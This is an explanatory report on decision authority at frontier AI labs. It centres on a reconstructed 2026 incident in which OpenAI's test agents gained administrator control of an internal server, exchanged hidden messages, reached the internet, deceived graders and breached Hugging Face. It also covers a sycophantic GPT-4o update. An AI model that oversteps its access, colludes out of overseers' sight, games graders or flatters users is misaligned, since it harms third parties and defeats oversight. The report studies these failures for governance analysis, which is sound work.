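Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model had crossed a capability threshold and whether to deploy it. The officer's job was to make sure the company followed the policy. Before going ahead, the two had to show their decision and the evidence to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors. The policy had no rule for settling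 a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. Anthropic replaced this version with version 3.0 in February 2026, so the current roles may differ.

Google DeepMind relies on committees to review these decisions. Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that scores above an "alert threshold" in testing may be close to a dangerous capability. The company then draws up a response plan, which corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review. If a model has reached a dangerous level, the company can't release it generally until the appropriate body accepts the safety case. A committee brings in several points of view, but an employee with an urgent problem can't easily tell which member to call.

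| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overturn it | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 and 2026 frameworks) | SAG | Chief executive or a designated person | The board | SAG's advice and reasons, and a justification for accepting the risk |
| Anthropic (2025 policy, since replaced) | Staff who assess the model, sometimes outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and trust hear before deployment, with no explicit veto at that step | Capability report, feedback and decision |
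| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | Teams that test the model and plan the response | Corporate governance bodies | No named person or body | Response plan and safety case |

Three other companies published shorter rules in 2025. Meta left approval to a leadership team, which could also ask for more testing or safeguards. Microsoft gave the final decision to the executives in charge of its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. xAI planned to name a "risk owner" for each major danger, which assigns responsibility for working on it but doesn't establish who has the final say when people disagree.

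### A disagreement over a running test

In the hypothetical test from the previous section, AI agents practise breaking into computers, and an alert has raised the estimated chance of danger to 14%. The product manager wants to continue and the lawyer wants to halt. Nobody plans to release the model soon.

At OpenAI, they would first have to work out whether the Preparedness Framework applied. It covers releases, important agents that only employees use, and models in development if the company forecasts severe harm. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The lawyer fears a loss of $20 million, which is far below that threshold. The 2026 framework sets a lower threshold, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but it mostly covers models that OpenAI has already released. It covers internal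 models only "in some cases", when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

The Preparedness Framework also has a fast track, in which SAG considers an urgent report and SAG's chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership. This would suit the lawyer, but the fast track is also limited to risks of severe harm.

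OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which covers how staff rate an incident and whom they notify, and a separate Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan. An AI agent attacking a server could fall under both. OpenAI's public summary doesn't identify who chooses between the plans or who decides when responders disagree. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported in September that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues, but better reporting doesn't by itself settle who decides what to do about a problem.

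OpenAI wrote in its technical report that on June 27, 2026, its on-call staff "advised" that stopping the evaluation was not required. It did not name anyone with the authority to accept or reject that advice.

Control Room, OpenAI's new system for stopping research jobs, has since made halting easier. According to CIOL, a researcher can give the order, so the lawyer may only need to persuade a researcher, not the manager. Raj adds that every research job involving agents now needs an approved safety case. Neither CIOL nor Raj explains who approves the safety case or who may restart a job. The right to restart is as important as the right to stop, because a halt achieves very little if the manager can restart the test a minute later.

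Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the lawyer could at least have contacted the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided how to interpret the policy and received reports of possible breaches. Anthropic had also promised procedures for emergencies such as a pause in training at a capability threshold, a security incident involving the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and serious weaknesses in released models. The list was open-ended but did not mention an agent escaping from a test. At Google DeepMind, a committee would have a clear role if the model had passed an alert threshold. If the agents were behaving strangely but their scores were below the threshold, the lawyer would find little in the framework to cite.

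This gap probably exists because the frameworks were designed to tie safeguards to what a model can do, while an incident involves something a model has done. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three policies and found that they shared a basic design, in which companies test a model's capabilities and halt development or release if their protections are too weak for them. Companies can plan for a test result months ahead, but they have much less time to work out who is in charge when a security alert arrives at night.

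### How outsiders scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, drawn from good practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern that process. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

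The median score for governance was 20%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion. For governance it was 75%, which is 55 percentage points above the median and the largest gap of the four areas. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk are still in development. If so, most companies could improve their decision rules without waiting for scientific advances.

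Companies scored particularly low on independent checks. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft, G42 and Cohere each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. The study also found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

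Vague wording can help a company avoid fines. California's SB-53, a law on frontier AI developers, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is unclear. A promise to escalate problems "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a rule naming the person who must approve a risky test.

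The scores measure whether a written commitment exists, not how good it is or whether anyone follows it, and they depend on the scorers' judgement. The benchmark comes from earlier work by Campos and colleagues, and Campos is also one of the scorers, so a company might reasonably object that it never agreed to this standard. The study also predates OpenAI's 2026 framework and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

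The study counts risk culture as part of governance, but readers can learn little from a framework about whether employees feel able to speak up. The two OpenAI employees in the DT Next story said their emails about monitoring changed nothing, although they worked under a framework that lets anyone at the company raise a concern about how it is applied.

### Formal and real authority

Even a perfect framework would only specify who is supposed to decide. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished "formal authority", the right to decide, from "real authority", effective control over the decision. A boss with formal authority often lacks the time to study a question. If she trusts a subordinate's interests to be close enough to her own, she approves what the subordinate proposes, and the subordinate then has real authority.

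Suppose an AI developer's executives learn enough to form their own view in 20% of cases, and its safety group does so in 90%. The executives decide for themselves in that 20%. In the other 80%, they follow the safety group whenever it has a view, which happens in 72% of all cases (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8%, nobody knows enough to propose a change.

If the executives start looking into 60% of cases themselves, the safety group's share drops to 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. The group may then decide that its research is no longer worth the effort. If it forms a view in only 50% of cases, its share falls to 20%, and the cases in which nobody knows enough rise from 8% to 20%. Close supervision can therefore leave the company less informed, even though it gives executives more control. Aghion and Tirole also argued that subordinates gain real authority when their boss is overloaded or a decision is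 urgent. Both conditions are common during an incident, which may be why on-call staff can in effect make the decision through their advice.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, nothing happens if nobody is informed. At an AI developer, a test usually continues in that situation, which gives an advantage to whoever wants to continue unless the company changes the default. Control Room changes it in one narrow case, by refusing all requests for model output if its own service fails.

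The best-known clash between formal and real authority at an AI company took place at OpenAI in November 2023. The board had the right to dismiss the chief executive, and on November 17 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered both men jobs, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow them unless the board resigned. Within five days Altman was set to return, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

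Poor information was part of the board's problem. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. But the directors lost mainly because the staff could leave and had somewhere else to work. The simple model above leaves out this kind of power. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

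WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI, concluded that the board had acted because of a breakdown of trust and not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development, so the episode should not be treated as a vote on safety. The firm also found that the board had been within its rights. The episode still matters for disagreements over risk, because the power to reverse a chief executive's decision is less useful if using it might lead most of the staff to leave. Directors who remember 2023 have a reason to hesitate before using that power.

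An earlier case shows how a decision can bypass the people with formal authority. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve powerful models before they were deployed. In June 2024 The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used the model. It later acknowledged that they had and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand, but said approval came later.

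Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), reports that OpenAI's independent directors heard about the test only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting. If that is right, two bodies with formal authority missed the decision because nobody asked the safety board or told the directors, and people who didn't know about the deployment couldn't veto it.

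OpenAI's safety department now reports to Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would give safety engineers an earlier say in model development, product design and launches. That could increase their real authority, because people who are involved early know more and can object while changes are still easy to make. However, their boss is responsible for research as well as safety, and may have a higher threshold for acting than a head of safety would.

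The people who write the reports may also have changed. In the 2023 version of the framework, the Preparedness team compiled the evidence for SAG, but whether that team still exists is disputed. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, says other groups have taken over its duties. If that is right, SAG kept the same formal role but came to rely on different people for its evidence.

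If the employees in the DT Next story are right, Brockman and Stuckey, rather than Altman, held most of the real authority over daily security at OpenAI. This is consistent with the Preparedness Framework, which lets the chief executive designate someone else to decide and doesn't cover most daily security questions. But it means that an employee worried about a test would have needed to convince the president or the security chief, whatever SAG thought.

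An outside researcher had a similar experience. In September 2026 Patrick Wardle, of the security non-profit Objective-See Foundation, reported a flaw that could expose a user's ChatGPT history on a compromised device. His report sat in OpenAI's official system for such reports until he contacted friends at the company and Stuckey directly. Once he had reached someone with the authority to act on it, the report went to the right engineers and OpenAI fixed the flaw. An OpenAI spokesman told the Times that the company takes security reports seriously and has internal channels for safety concerns.

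## Why was the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach not stopped earlier?

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11, 2026. Nobody is known to have acted on the signs that appeared in late May. On June 27, on-call staff advised letting a test continue. In early July, staff interrupted the tests but restarted them about two days later.

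The dates come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report. They are probably reliable, since several are embarrassing for the company, but the report contains very little about why people made their choices.

| Date | What staff knew | Who could have acted | What they chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen an agent using a message board and agents going online against the rules | Whoever ran the training, whom OpenAI does not name | No action on record |
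| June 27 | On-call responders had traced a suspicious scan to ExploitGym and found the message board | Whoever received their advice | To let the evaluation continue |
| July 5–6 | Responders had found a takeover of the Artifactory server, but the leaders of incident response were unaware of the board | The leaders of incident response | To repair and rebuild the server |
| July 7 | The repairs were in place | Whoever approved the restart | To resume the evaluations |
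| July 11–13 | Nothing about the break-in | Nobody, without an alert | No decision |
| July 19–20 | Responders had found a new compromise, then stolen Hugging Face credentials | Incident responders | To stop ExploitGym and tell Hugging Face |

### Late May

The trouble began in training, before the ExploitGym tests. On May 8, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent a task that depended on files the agent could not reach. While looking for a workaround, the agent left a file on the Artifactory server. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking if anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found the notes and added their own, and by May 26 agents were using the server to reach the internet.

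Around that time, an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not name the team or describe what it did next. An agent using the internet may have been less alarming than it sounds, because OpenAI allowed some research jobs limited internet access and barred others. OpenAI's report calls the access "disallowed", but it was written in hindsight, and it is unclear whether the team recognised the access as a violation at the time.

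One team at OpenAI knew something, but there is no public evidence that the information reached anyone with the authority to stop the training. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* therefore goes further than the evidence when it says that OpenAI "knew in late May".

The delay had consequences that were hard to foresee in May. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, compiled a chronology from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. On June 11, sixteen days after the agents first got online through the server, OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model that could read the messages earlier agents had left on the server. This was apparently the model that later led the break-in. OpenAI found afterwards that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during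 one of the training runs that produced it, and that training had reinforced this behaviour.

Clearing the server before June 11 would therefore have closed a security hole and also given the next model less practice. It would have taken fairly little work, since responders rebuilt the server in a few hours in July.

### June 27

On June 27 a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a systematic search of a network for ways in. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to be stopped. OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons or said whether anyone disagreed.

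There is a reasonable defence of the advice. A port sweep is roughly what a test like ExploitGym would produce, so once responders had traced the alert to a hacking test, they may have felt that they had explained it. They also seem to have missed the most serious fact, which was that agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before. OpenAI describes responders finding evidence of this only on July 5.

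The message board is harder to explain away, because the agents were working on separate tasks and had no official reason to talk to one another. With the invented figures from the earlier example, if a message board is five times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, the board alone raises the estimate of danger from 2% to about 9%. The lawyer, whose threshold is 5%, would then stop the test, while the product manager, whose threshold is 20%, would let it run.

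The May team had also seen unauthorised internet access. If that too is five times as likely when the danger is real, the estimate rises to about 34%, and both advisers would stop. The two signals overlap, because agents that share tips are more likely to get online. But even if the overlap halved the factor of five for internet access, the estimate would still be just over 20%. With these made-up numbers, the May team's knowledge would have made a debatable decision easy.

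OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts the on-call staff had already traced to harmless tests, and the real advice can't be judged fairly without that number. June 27 was a Saturday, so fewer colleagues may have been available to consult, although OpenAI does not mention staffing.

### July 5 to 7

The agents' activity overloaded the Artifactory server late on July 4, and it stopped working. When responders investigated the next day, they found an unauthorised account and add-ons that could run commands, which meant somebody had taken over the server at administrator level. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was online less than five and a half hours after they opened a security incident. They also blocked the weakness the agents had used and reported it to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations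 on July 7.

This was a quick and competent repair of a faulty server, and at first it seemed to work. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed on July 6. But shortly after midnight UTC on July 8, agents were back on the public internet, and by that afternoon they had built another message board.

The leaders in charge of the response still did not know about the first message board, although on-call responders had found it eight days before the repair. Communication therefore seems to have failed among the people who handle incidents, as well as from researchers to security staff, unless the on-call staff belonged to a separate team. The responders also preserved the old server's storage, so they probably still had many of the agents' messages.

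The July 7 restart seems to have mattered more than the June 27 advice. If the on-call staff had recommended a halt in June, their colleagues might have made the same repairs and restarted the tests a few days later, as they did in July. To prevent the breach, somebody had to ask why the agents kept attacking the server, as well as how they had got in. The immediate fixes that OpenAI lists for July 5 and 6 all concerned the server or the agents' access to it, not the models' behaviour.

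OpenAI later found that the agents, in their written reasoning, had been "highly explicit" about trying to deceive the test's automated graders. Someone who read that reasoning at the time might have realised that agents this determined would treat the repaired server as one more obstacle. But nobody had yet seen a group of AI agents attack another company without instructions, and the test had just found a security flaw, as it was meant to. Leaders who did not know about the message board could easily have seen the episode as an embarrassing bug.

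It is not clear who approved the restart. In its August plan, OpenAI promises to clarify who has the right to pause work during a misalignment incident and who approves "restoration" afterwards, which suggests that not everyone knew this in July.

### July 8 to 20

OpenAI's timeline lists no alert to its staff between the restart and July 19. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company's monitoring did not warn the researchers running the evaluation, and that OpenAI learned about the break-in a week after it happened. Staff therefore had no disagreement during the attack about whether to stop the evaluation, because they did not know about the break-in.

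The alert on July 19 came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of OpenAI's storage services, including some that belonged to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

The responders stopped ExploitGym before they had any reason to connect it with Hugging Face, so they did not need evidence of harm to outsiders to halt a test. Three weeks earlier, on-call staff had traced an alert about a scan to the same evaluation and advised against stopping it. The July alert concerned accounts and permissions, which is more worrying than a scan, and it came two weeks after a confirmed takeover. Either difference could explain why the responders stopped the evaluation this time.

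At a conference in November, Sam Altman described how he learned the scale of the incident. According to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026), a member of the security team messaged him that they had seen nothing like it in their career. He does not appear to have said when he received the message. OpenAI's report mentions no involvement by Altman or any other top executive in the decisions of May, June or early July.

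### Scattered information and an unfamiliar kind of incident

OpenAI attributes the slow response partly to how its staff divided up the problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company says it first understood the breach "primarily as a security issue" and only later saw it as a case of models using forbidden strategies to solve hard tasks.

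This account fits the July restart well. A security responder tries to find and close the vulnerability an intruder used, which is usually enough to stop that attack. This helps much less when the intruder is the company's own model, because the company will run the model again and its tendencies will be the same. An alignment researcher might have worried more about those tendencies, but nothing in the report indicates that one took part in the decision.

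The relevant information was also spread among different people. The May incident began with tasks that agents could not complete, and the ExploitGym paper had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible too. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Someone who knew about both the May incident and ExploitGym's unsolved tasks might have expected trouble, but would still have had to guess at the connection, which OpenAI established only after studying the records.

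Scattered information is a much weaker explanation for what happened on June 27. The responders had the scan, the evaluation and the message board in front of them, and still advised carrying on. They may not have known what the May team knew, or may not have seen agents talking to one another as a security matter. OpenAI's account is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that they understood the situation reasonably well and did not think it was worth stopping a test.

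OpenAI also had an interest in this explanation, because a failure to connect facts sounds less blameworthy than a decision to take a risk. Axios noted that OpenAI published its report in the same week that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. The report is good evidence of which groups had which facts, but not of what they thought about them.

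The danger was not entirely new to OpenAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has pointed out that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Yet Greg Brockman, speaking alongside Altman in November, said it was new for models to be capable enough to make the company think about safety, security and alignment. OpenAI had foreseen the general threat but had not prepared its staff to recognise it when it started as a note asking for a missing file.

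### Pressure to release on time

The New York Times offered a different explanation on September 29, 2026, in a story by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman that DT Next reprinted. According to the story, two employees warned executives about monitoring and were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet release dates. The employees said that no extra security measures followed.

They also said that for months workers had raised concerns about testing and asked about weaknesses in software the company used to manage day-to-day safety, and that each time managers had brushed the questions aside or acted too slowly.

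OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Times that the company took such reports seriously, that it kept improving its security practices but recognised "a need to move faster", and that it had slowed some AI development. His published reply neither confirms nor denies the email exchange. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason for some caution, but its reporters saw the messages, so the story does not depend only on what two unhappy employees remembered.

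The part of the employees' complaint that outsiders can check appears to be right. OpenAI acknowledges that it had mainly monitored the reasoning of models its staff used for coding, and had paid less attention to research work such as tests. The company and its critics disagree about why this gap existed.

OpenAI's actions after the breach also suggest that it could have assigned more people to this work earlier. According to Infobae, it moved a quarter of its product engineers to work only on safety. However, the case for doing so was much less obvious before July.

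David Robinson, a former employee who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's releases, supports the broader criticism. He resigned in the autumn. In an essay described in MK.ru's *Руководитель службы безопасности ушел из-за проблем с ИИ* (2026), he wrote that the company rushes from one launch to the next and cannot take the care that safety requires. He also called incidents like the Hugging Face attack typical of the industry. As MK.ru describes it, the essay does not discuss the decisions of June 27 or July 7.

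Release pressure explains those two decisions less directly than headlines suggest. The story does not name the executives, date the emails or identify the tests, so the warning may not have concerned ExploitGym. Nothing published shows that the on-call staff knew about the executives' answer or were thinking about a launch. The internal prototype mainly responsible for the breach also had no release date. Release pressure is more plausible for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, which OpenAI did release.

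California's lawsuit, filed on November 16, makes the strongest version of the argument about pressure. Bonta called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Altman rejected the state's account, and Pusateri replied that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

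### Can both explanations hold?

Release pressure and scattered information can both be part of the explanation, partly because they concern different decisions. Release pressure could explain why OpenAI entered the summer with so little monitoring of its tests. Scattered information could explain why its staff made poor use of the few warnings they got. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs, as CBS News puts it, which is consistent with both explanations.

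Better monitoring might have helped even if nobody had passed on the May observations. In October, OpenAI replayed the July records through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay has the same hindsight problem as OpenAI's earlier claim about its monitoring. A September case is more convincing. Within 15 minutes, the system caught a model reaching the internet during training, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

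But more alerts would not have been enough. On June 27 the monitoring tool worked and the responders traced the activity to its source, yet the test continued. If OpenAI had granted the two employees everything they asked for, it might only have had more alerts like that one. Someone also had to be willing to stop a test on incomplete evidence. OpenAI has since tried to encourage this with a rule about pausing when staff cannot explain an alert.

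The pressure to keep testing may also be partly why the information was scattered. Staff who have heard that the tests must keep moving may not report an odd message on a server, or may advise against a halt that they expect executives to refuse. Research on employee silence makes this plausible, but no published evidence shows that it happened here. The on-call staff may just as well have judged the alert on its merits and got it wrong.

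### What remains unknown

The largest gap is that OpenAI's report doesn't establish whether the team that saw the agents in May told anyone. If its members told nobody, OpenAI had a problem with reporting, and the next question would be whether they lacked a channel or lacked confidence in it. If they told somebody who dismissed the concern, the problem was closer to the one the Times describes.

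It is also unclear whether a release timetable came up when staff decided to resume testing on July 7. The outside review by METR and Redwood Research starts too late to explain the decisions made in May and June. OpenAI's separate review of how it handles alignment incidents could fill some of these gaps if the company publishes it.

Neither Congress nor the SSC appears to have published any findings by late November 2026. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation with a letter to Altman on September 9, citing "new, disturbing evidence", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that other lawmakers had also sent questions.

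If the California case proceeds, the state could seek the executives' emails and the on-call staff's messages from June 27. Bonta says OpenAI did not supply the details his investigators requested about the 80 incidents, according to a CNBC report relayed in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026). The lawsuit could also make voluntary disclosure less likely. The OpenAI Foundation, the SSC's parent organisation, is a named defendant, so it now has a legal reason to be careful about what it publishes.

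## When has safety advice delayed or stopped a release or a training run?

OpenAI went ahead with launches in May 2024 and April 2025 that some of its staff had doubts about. In 2026, it paused training twice and dropped a planned release. Anthropic also suspended some of its testing and training that summer. Accounts of the two launches describe disagreement inside OpenAI, but there is much less evidence of disagreement over the 2026 decisions, and a company can pause because everyone agrees that it should.

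### GPT-4o in May 2024

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big launch under its Preparedness Framework, which was then a few months old. The company's leaders set a May launch date, and testers compressed the evaluations for catastrophic risk into one week despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," said one of three unnamed sources in a July 2024 Washington Post story, which the Sun Journal carried. According to the story, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the testing had begun.

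The employees wanted more time, but they were in a weak position to challenge a fixed launch date because they had no particular danger to point to and expected GPT-4o to pass. Safety staff also disagreed about whether more time was needed. A representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the Post that the timing was "squeezed" but that a week was enough. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, denied that the company had cut corners.

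The representative also said that in April he and company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, agreed on a "fallback plan" as a compromise. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This meant OpenAI could act on a bad result without delaying the launch, but it didn't address the concern of employees who thought a week was too short to find a problem. The team also had to warn SAG that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

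OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May. Its rules at the time allowed it to deploy only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower after safeguards, so GPT-4o presumably got such a rating. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside testers worked on the model between early March and late June, so some of their work came after the launch. Some of that later testing may have covered features that OpenAI had held back at launch. OpenAI published the card on August 8, about three months after the launch.

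Nothing in the Post's story suggests that the short tests missed a catastrophic risk. Held said the company would allow more time in future. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was criticizing the company in general, so his resignation is weak evidence about that week of testing.

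### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year later OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, told them what they wanted to hear, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened.

During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several "reward signals" and adjusts the model to produce more of the answers that score well. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked useful on their own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

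Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of users on the old one, and the users with the new version seemed to like it. But some of the internal experts who tested the model by talking to it thought that its tone and style had changed, and some said it felt slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy in that testing, although staff had discussed the risk for a while.

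The users' reactions conflicted with the experts' impressions, and OpenAI launched because of the users' reactions. It has not named the people who decided. The experts were experienced model designers, not a safety team, so this was more a disagreement about how to judge a model than a dispute between a safety department and a commercial one.

OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company later called the launch "the wrong call" and acknowledged that sycophantic behaviour could affect users' mental health.

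Waiting would probably have done OpenAI little harm. The old version worked, and OpenAI had not planned to announce the update because it expected the changes to be so subtle. Commercial pressure is therefore a less convincing explanation here than for the 2024 launch.

### Why unease loses to a measured gain

A better explanation is that the A/B test only appeared to be evidence against the experts' worry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one update in ten has a serious flaw, and that experts are three times as likely to feel uneasy about a flawed update as about a sound one. Their unease then raises the odds of a serious flaw from 10:90 to 30:90, which is a probability of 25%.

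Then the A/B test comes back positive. If managers think a positive result is three times as likely for a sound update as for a flawed one, the odds that the update is flawed fall to 30 to 270. That is a probability of 10%, the same as before the experts raised their doubts. But people often like flattery. If users like a sycophantic update as much as a sound one, a positive result is equally likely either way, and the estimate should stay at 25%.

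OpenAI's A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had probably encouraged the sycophancy during training. The model had learned to please raters, and it then did well in tests that measured user approval.

An executive can't easily weigh a warning that a model is "slightly off" against a delay, because the warning includes no probability or estimate of the loss. A product manager can measure how much more users like the new version. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before launch, and it used its tests for deception and false statements mostly to track progress, not to block releases. The experts who gave the warning therefore had no failed test to cite and had to rely on persuasion.

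Managers can reasonably discount this kind of unease if experts think most updates feel odd and nearly all of them turn out fine. OpenAI has not published how often its experts had similar doubts about updates that later did well, so it is hard to know whether the decision was unreasonable or only unlucky.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to consider blocking launches over deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.

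### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI said in its newsletter that it was not pausing all research, training or customer-facing products.

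The pause was still expensive. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring a model takes about a fifth as much computing power as running it. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first, so the pause evidently delayed safety researchers too.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks. It restarted the large training run on August 28. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, but that the safeguards were good enough to release it with tighter limits on its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

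Part of the case for release came from a simulation based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging but less informative about unfamiliar situations, because OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already understood.

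Very little is public about the internal debate. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Dan Shipper, chief executive of another company, Every, said OpenAI's researchers were worried because the problem seemed more widespread and longer-lasting than they had first thought. This is an outsider's account. Nobody has reported that a product or research leader opposed the pause.

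If anything, OpenAI's leaders publicly favored caution. Infobae's *OpenAI estudia frenar sus sistemas de inteligencia artificial más avanzados* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes a staff meeting in September at which Altman raised the possibility of slowing the most advanced work and wanted rivals to do the same. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had published an article arguing that companies should coordinate to slow down when safety requires it. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for a way to moderate the pace of development. Managers and researchers may still have argued about how long to pause or which jobs to restart, but they seem to have agreed on the need for caution.

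OpenAI's second pause followed the configuration error in September and lasted 11 days. It covered training, evaluation and any other use of its most capable models with software tools. By then OpenAI had a rule for alerts about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The safety, security and research teams are all paged, and they should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The September pause went well beyond the activity that triggered it, so somebody must have decided to do more than the rule required. OpenAI has not said who made that decision or described any discussion beforehand.

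During an 11-day pause in training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI could have looked for these flaws without stopping its other work, but the models in training could then have used them for another 11 days.

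Training resumed on October 1 without internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this as of October 22.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

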